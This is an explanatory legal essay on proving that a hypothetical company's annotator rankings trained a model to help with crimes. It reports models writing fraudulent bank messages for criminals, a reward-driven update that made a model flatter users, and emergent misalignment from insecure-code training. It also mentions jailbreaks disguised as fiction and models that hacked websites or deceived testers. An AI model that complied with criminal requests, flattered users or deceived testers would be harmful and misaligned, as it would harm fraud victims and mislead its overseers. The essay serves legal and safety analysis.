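To prove knowledge, a lawyer has to connect a warning to a person and a date. An email in a manager's inbox is weak evidence unless a reply, a meeting note or a later decision shows that she read it. A warning that arrived after training can prove what she knew while she kept the model running, but not what she knew during training.

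The table gives the usual inference from each kind of evidence and what might change it.

| Evidence | What it points to | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline versions that never contained a criminal-request exception | Negligence | Annotators used an exception in another document |
| A version history in which someone deleted the exception | Recklessness, if that person knew what the exception prevented | A narrower rule or a tested filter replaced it |
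| Quality-control scores that penalised refusals of plainly criminal requests | Negligence, or recklessness if managers reviewed examples | Software calculated the scores and nobody looked at them |
| Annotators' questions about criminal requests | Negligence if nobody read them, recklessness if a manager did and carried on | The company corrected the instruction promptly |
| An internal warning that a manager overruled | Recklessness | She had checked that another safeguard worked |
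| A test before release in which refusals collapsed | Recklessness, if whoever approved the release saw the result | A filter blocked the same requests |
| A success measure that rewarded more compliance with criminal requests | Purpose, at least that the model should comply | The team used the figure to reduce compliance |
| A scoring guide that preferred the fake message most likely to fool a victim | Purpose that the deception should work | The company used the messages as examples to avoid |

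Former xAI employees' accounts of ignored warnings belong in the fifth row, but a court would want their testimony or the messages they sent.

### An experiment with 400 requests

Firm F could admit all of this and still deny that the rankings changed its model. An expert can test that by retraining the model without the compliance labels (the pairs in which annotators preferred helping with a crime to refusing) and keeping the rest of the training the same. The expert then sends 400 criminal requests to each version.

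Suppose Firm F used the strongest training setting in the earlier arithmetic, at which compliance rose to 95%.

| Version | Refusals out of 400 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 380 | 95% |
| Trained without the compliance labels | 368 | 92% |
| Released version | 20 | 5% |

The effect of the labels is the difference between the last two rows:

effect = 92% − 5% = 87 percentage points

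A different set of 400 requests would give a slightly different answer. The usual 95% margin of error, treating the two results as independent, is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.034

The margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the labels account for a fall of roughly 84 to 90 points. The other 3 points, from 95% to 92%, came with the rest of the training, but that difference has the same margin of error and could be chance.

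Firm F's expert would probably attack the parts of the experiment that the margin of error doesn't cover. Training involves randomness, so two models trained on identical data can behave differently. Training several copies of each version would address this. If the copies trained without the labels refuse between 355 and 380 requests and those trained with the labels refuse between 12 and 31, randomness cannot explain the gap.

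Someone also has to decide which answers count as refusals. Random mistakes would tend to shrink the measured gap between versions, but a reviewer who was harsher on one version could widen it. To prevent that bias, people could read all 800 answers from the last two versions without knowing which model wrote them.

The right comparison depends on what the victim says Firm F did wrong. Removing the labels tests what would have happened if annotators had never ranked these pairs. If she says Firm F left out an exception for criminal requests, the expert should instead train a version of the model on rankings made with that exception. By the earlier arithmetic, that version would refuse almost all 400 requests, so the effect would be even larger.

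Retraining a large model is expensive, and an outside expert would need Firm F's data and code. A cheaper test uses the reward model, which was trained directly on the rankings. If it consistently scores help with crimes higher than refusals, the rankings were pushing the main model toward giving that help. The test doesn't measure how much the main model's behavior changed.

### Other reasons a model might stop refusing

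A company in Firm F's position would probably argue that something else weakened the refusals, such as ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that training on ten harmful examples could remove most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less.

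Later work found that even safety training can make a model less safe. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models’ Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, trained two open models on a mix of general-purpose examples and widely used safety data. Training the models to imitate good answers made one of them significantly less safe on both Chinese and American criminal requests, and the other less safe on the Chinese ones. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from ranked pairs of answers, did somewhat better but brought no consistent improvement. The general-purpose examples may have caused part of the decline.

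The 400-request experiment addresses this well. The model trained without the compliance labels received all of Firm F's other fine-tuning and lost only about 3 points.

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Yet it still refused most openly harmful requests, unlike a comparison model trained to accept them. Flawed code in Firm F's data would therefore poorly explain a collapse in refusals.

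The same finding may help the victim of a type of crime that the annotators' rankings didn't cover. If all the compliance labels were about fraud and a stalker used the model, his victim could argue that training on those labels also made the model comply with stalking requests. The expert should check this by reporting the 400 results separately for each type of crime.

User feedback is another possible cause. Ahmed and colleagues describe an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Criminals who give a thumbs-up to help with crimes could weaken a model's refusals in a similar way, even if the labelling instruction were sound. Firm F's training logs would show whether it used such ratings.

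Finally, users find ways round safeguards, for example by presenting a fraud as a scene in a novel. Testing a model with plain requests doesn't measure how often such tricks work. If Firm F blames a trick, the expert should replay the fraudster's conversation several times on both versions. If the version without the labels writes the message just as often, the labels probably made no difference to this victim.

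### Published tests of model behaviour

A lawyer without access to Firm F's systems might turn to published research, which is useful background but a poor substitute for testing Firm F's model.

SpecEval tests whether models follow their developers' published rules. Ahmed and colleagues took 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each, or 2,360 in total. They collected answers from 16 models made by six developers, and AI judges decided whether each answer followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 74% of the time in the paper's results, but the introduction gives 79%.

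A written exception for crimes doesn't prove that a model refuses them. A policy alone, good or bad, would not be enough for Firm F to defend itself or for a victim to prove what the model does.

The percentages need careful interpretation because many of the rules concern style, such as keeping refusals short, and the prompts deliberately include difficult cases. Google's rules came from a 2022 research project, so they may not describe what Google wanted from Gemini. The AI judges also made mistakes, such as marking several models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency because the rule on preventing imminent harm called for only generic advice.

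The study by Wang and colleagues is closer to Firm F's case. They define "complicit facilitation" as a model giving guidance or support that enables an illicit request. They built 5,747 such requests from Chinese and American court judgments, covering 269 types of offence and 50 criminal intents. They gave the requests to ten widely used models and had an AI grade the answers by fixed rules.

GPT-4o gave safe answers about 57% of the time in both the Chinese and American tests. Llama-3.1, the safest model, gave them 83% of the time in the Chinese tests and 85% in the American ones, while Magistral gave them 15% and 25% of the time.

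These results help Firm F in one respect. They show that models can comply with many criminal requests without any known always-comply rule, so a high compliance rate doesn't prove that a company had one. The models were generally safer on violent crimes than on non-violent ones, and in the Chinese cases GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were safer on crimes that carried long sentences. An expert hired by Firm F could therefore make its model look safer by choosing 400 test requests about murder and bombs. A sample based on real court cases would be harder to manipulate.

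"Complicit" here is not a legal finding. Some of the requests asked for a false excuse after the crime, when help usually no longer counts as complicity, and the study didn't examine what anyone at the companies knew.

### From the model's answer to the victim's loss

Even a perfect experiment on the model would not show whether, in the victim's own case, a model trained without the labels would have refused the fraudster, or whether a refusal would have prevented her loss.

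The 400 requests help with the first. The released version complied with 380 of them and the version without the labels with 32. Assume that the released version would comply with everything the other version would. Then, for a typical request that the released version carried out, the chance that the labels made the difference is

(380 − 32) / 380 ≈ 92%

This is well above the 50% that a civil claim normally requires. If the released version had complied with only 50 requests, the chance would be (50 − 32) / 50, or 36%, and the claim would probably fail. To exceed 50%, the labels must have more than doubled the compliance rate. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court applied the same arithmetic to statistical evidence that a drug had caused birth defects.

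The second question is harder for her. Firm F would say that the fraudster could have rephrased the request, used another model or written the message himself. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that a refusal would have stopped him. The overall chance that the labels caused her loss is then

0.92 × 0.60 ≈ 55%

At 50% instead of 60%, the result would be 46% and she would lose. The fraudster's messages may matter more here than any statistics. If he tried to write the message in broken English, failed, and then turned to Firm F's model, a refusal would probably have stopped him. A folder of convincing messages he had already written would suggest that a refusal would have made no difference.

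### Standards of proof

A civil claimant usually has to show that each element of her claim is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. English judges tell jurors that they must be sure of guilt to convict, and French criminal courts ask whether they have an "inner conviction" of guilt. None of these criminal standards has an official percentage.

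Long chains of evidence are weaker than they look. If all five facts were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

That would leave plenty of room for reasonable doubt. If each fact were 99% certain, the combined probability would be about 95%. American juries normally consider each element separately and don't multiply the probabilities. The five facts are also not independent. If an annotator asked about the fake bank message and a manager replied "rank it first", that exchange would help prove the instruction, the annotator's obedience and the manager's knowledge.

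The same evidence can therefore be enough in a civil case but not in a criminal one. The 400-request experiment could satisfy a civil court that the labels changed the model, and might satisfy a criminal court too. The courts are more likely to differ on the manager's state of mind. If the only evidence is an unanswered question that she probably read, a civil jury could find that she knew of the risk, but a criminal jury should have a reasonable doubt.

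### Getting documents through a court

American civil courts give claimants broad access to relevant documents through discovery, which can include internal messages about AI training. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in October 2025 to hand over Slack messages and emails about its training process. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she rejected most of OpenAI's confidentiality claims because the messages didn't qualify as legal advice. A victim of Firm F could ask for the messages in the project's chat room on the same basis.

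She should ask early, before routine deletion removes old messages. If Firm F destroys electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and a federal judge finds that it intended to deprive the other side of them, the judge can let jurors assume that the records were unfavourable to the firm.

Prosecutors can use search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. A company cannot resist them by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because American law gives that right only to individuals. A manager can refuse to answer questions about her own conduct, so documents matter more in criminal cases.

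### Lawyers' messages

The most revealing warnings may come from lawyers, but attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential requests for legal advice, and the replies, from evidence. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. Firm F can withhold its lawyer's memo on the missing exception, but not the instruction itself or the test results that the lawyer discussed. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary email about annotators doesn't make the email privileged.

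A company can lose attorney-client privilege by arguing that it acted in good faith. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about deleting data it had downloaded from LibGen, a pirate library. She thought the communications were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) says she ruled this way mainly because OpenAI had put its good faith at issue while using privilege to block questions about its state of mind.

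Wang's order then went to the district judge. Stein (2026) recounts in his ruling that the claimants also accused OpenAI of waiving privilege by giving "non-use" as a reason for the deletion. If other courts follow Wang's reasoning, Firm F will have to weigh the value of a manager's testimony that she honestly believed the filter made the instruction lawful against the risk of having to disclose her lawyers' advice.

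Privilege also doesn't protect advice that a client uses to commit or hide a crime or fraud. This crime-fraud exception applies only when there is more than a suspicion of wrongdoing, and Wang refused to apply it to OpenAI because the claimants had too little factual support. The exception could cover a request for help concealing the model's fraud results from a regulator, but asking a lawyer whether an always-comply rule is legal is an ordinary use of legal advice.

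Judges have disagreed about how broadly the crime-fraud exception applies. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, DC, applied it to communications in which Meta's lawyers, seeking to reduce legal liability, advised staff to amend research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) notes that she didn't decide whether Meta followed the advice.

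Three months later, a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). They appear to be the same documents. In July 2026 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's ruling because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had opposed the ruling. That test is hard for Meta to meet, so the decision does not fully endorse Williams's view.

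Judges can settle such disputes by reading the document privately, as one did in a copyright case against Meta (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Discovery Order*). In a criminal investigation, prosecutors can also use the crime-fraud exception to make a lawyer testify. *Understanding the Crime-Fraud Exception to the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Immunity* describes how the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election did this with the lawyer of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, before a grand jury.

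### Shareholders and whistleblowers

Delaware lets shareholders inspect certain company records before they sue if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. Since 2025, the law has normally limited them to formal records such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Those records are often enough to support a claim that directors never discussed the model's safety, but they would rarely include a labelling instruction. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, generally excludes emails and text messages from inspection.

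Employees and annotators can reveal documents that nobody else knows to ask for, but they take a risk. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, June 2025) found that no federal law specifically protected AI staff who reported dangers. Financial laws protect reports of securities fraud, and many state laws protect only employees who identify an illegal act. An annotator who reports being told to reward fake bank messages can point to fraud, so she is in a better position than someone warning about a distant danger that no law addresses. California's SB 53 has since added protection for some employees who report catastrophic risks, but Firm F's frauds fall below its threshold.

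Confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking up even when the law protects them. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who believed that going to the government would have breached agreements with the company. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI had also used non-disparagement agreements, which staff felt they had to sign to keep their shares, but it dropped those agreements after public criticism.

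A private agreement doesn't override a subpoena. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. An annotator could therefore give Firm F's instruction to a prosecutor, but the Act wouldn't protect her if she gave it to a newspaper.

AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has published 22 case studies, 16 of them anonymous. Five of the anonymous cases involve xAI. AIWI drew them from public reports and didn't ask the companies to corroborate them. Its account of xAI therefore repeats what journalists had already published and shouldn't count as an independent source.

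### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony before it sues. On 14 October 2026 it sent demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies.

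Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said, without giving details, that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony is useful because a manager can explain who approved a rule and what an ambiguous phrase meant.

In the FTC's investigation, "safeguarding practices" could include labelling instructions, although the published descriptions don't mention them. If the FTC also requested marketing material, it could compare a company's promises with its training. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may never examine how annotators ranked criminal requests.

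### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Claimants in many European countries cannot get documents as easily as Americans can. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), partly makes up for this. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if the evidence included millions of ranked pairs of responses.

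The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive lets her rely on presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
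- It must also presume a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a stalker used Firm F's model to find and injure a woman in Germany. If Firm F defied a court order to disclose its labelling instruction, the court would presume that the model was defective unless Firm F proved otherwise. The 400-request experiment would then be more useful to Firm F than to her, but the results would defeat its defence. Firm F also couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the stalker, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's acts.

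The EU's ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent might trigger the presumption about safety rules. A victim would have to persuade the court that the ban counts as a mandatory product safety requirement, and that she suffered a medically recognised psychological injury or other damage the directive covers.

The directive would not help the woman who fell for the fake bank message. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to fraud alone. She would have to sue under national law and usually prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in such cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies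 clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules.

Each country also has to pass its own law before people can use the product liability directive against a private company. The German parliament passed its law in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), so an Austrian victim may have to wait for the new presumptions.
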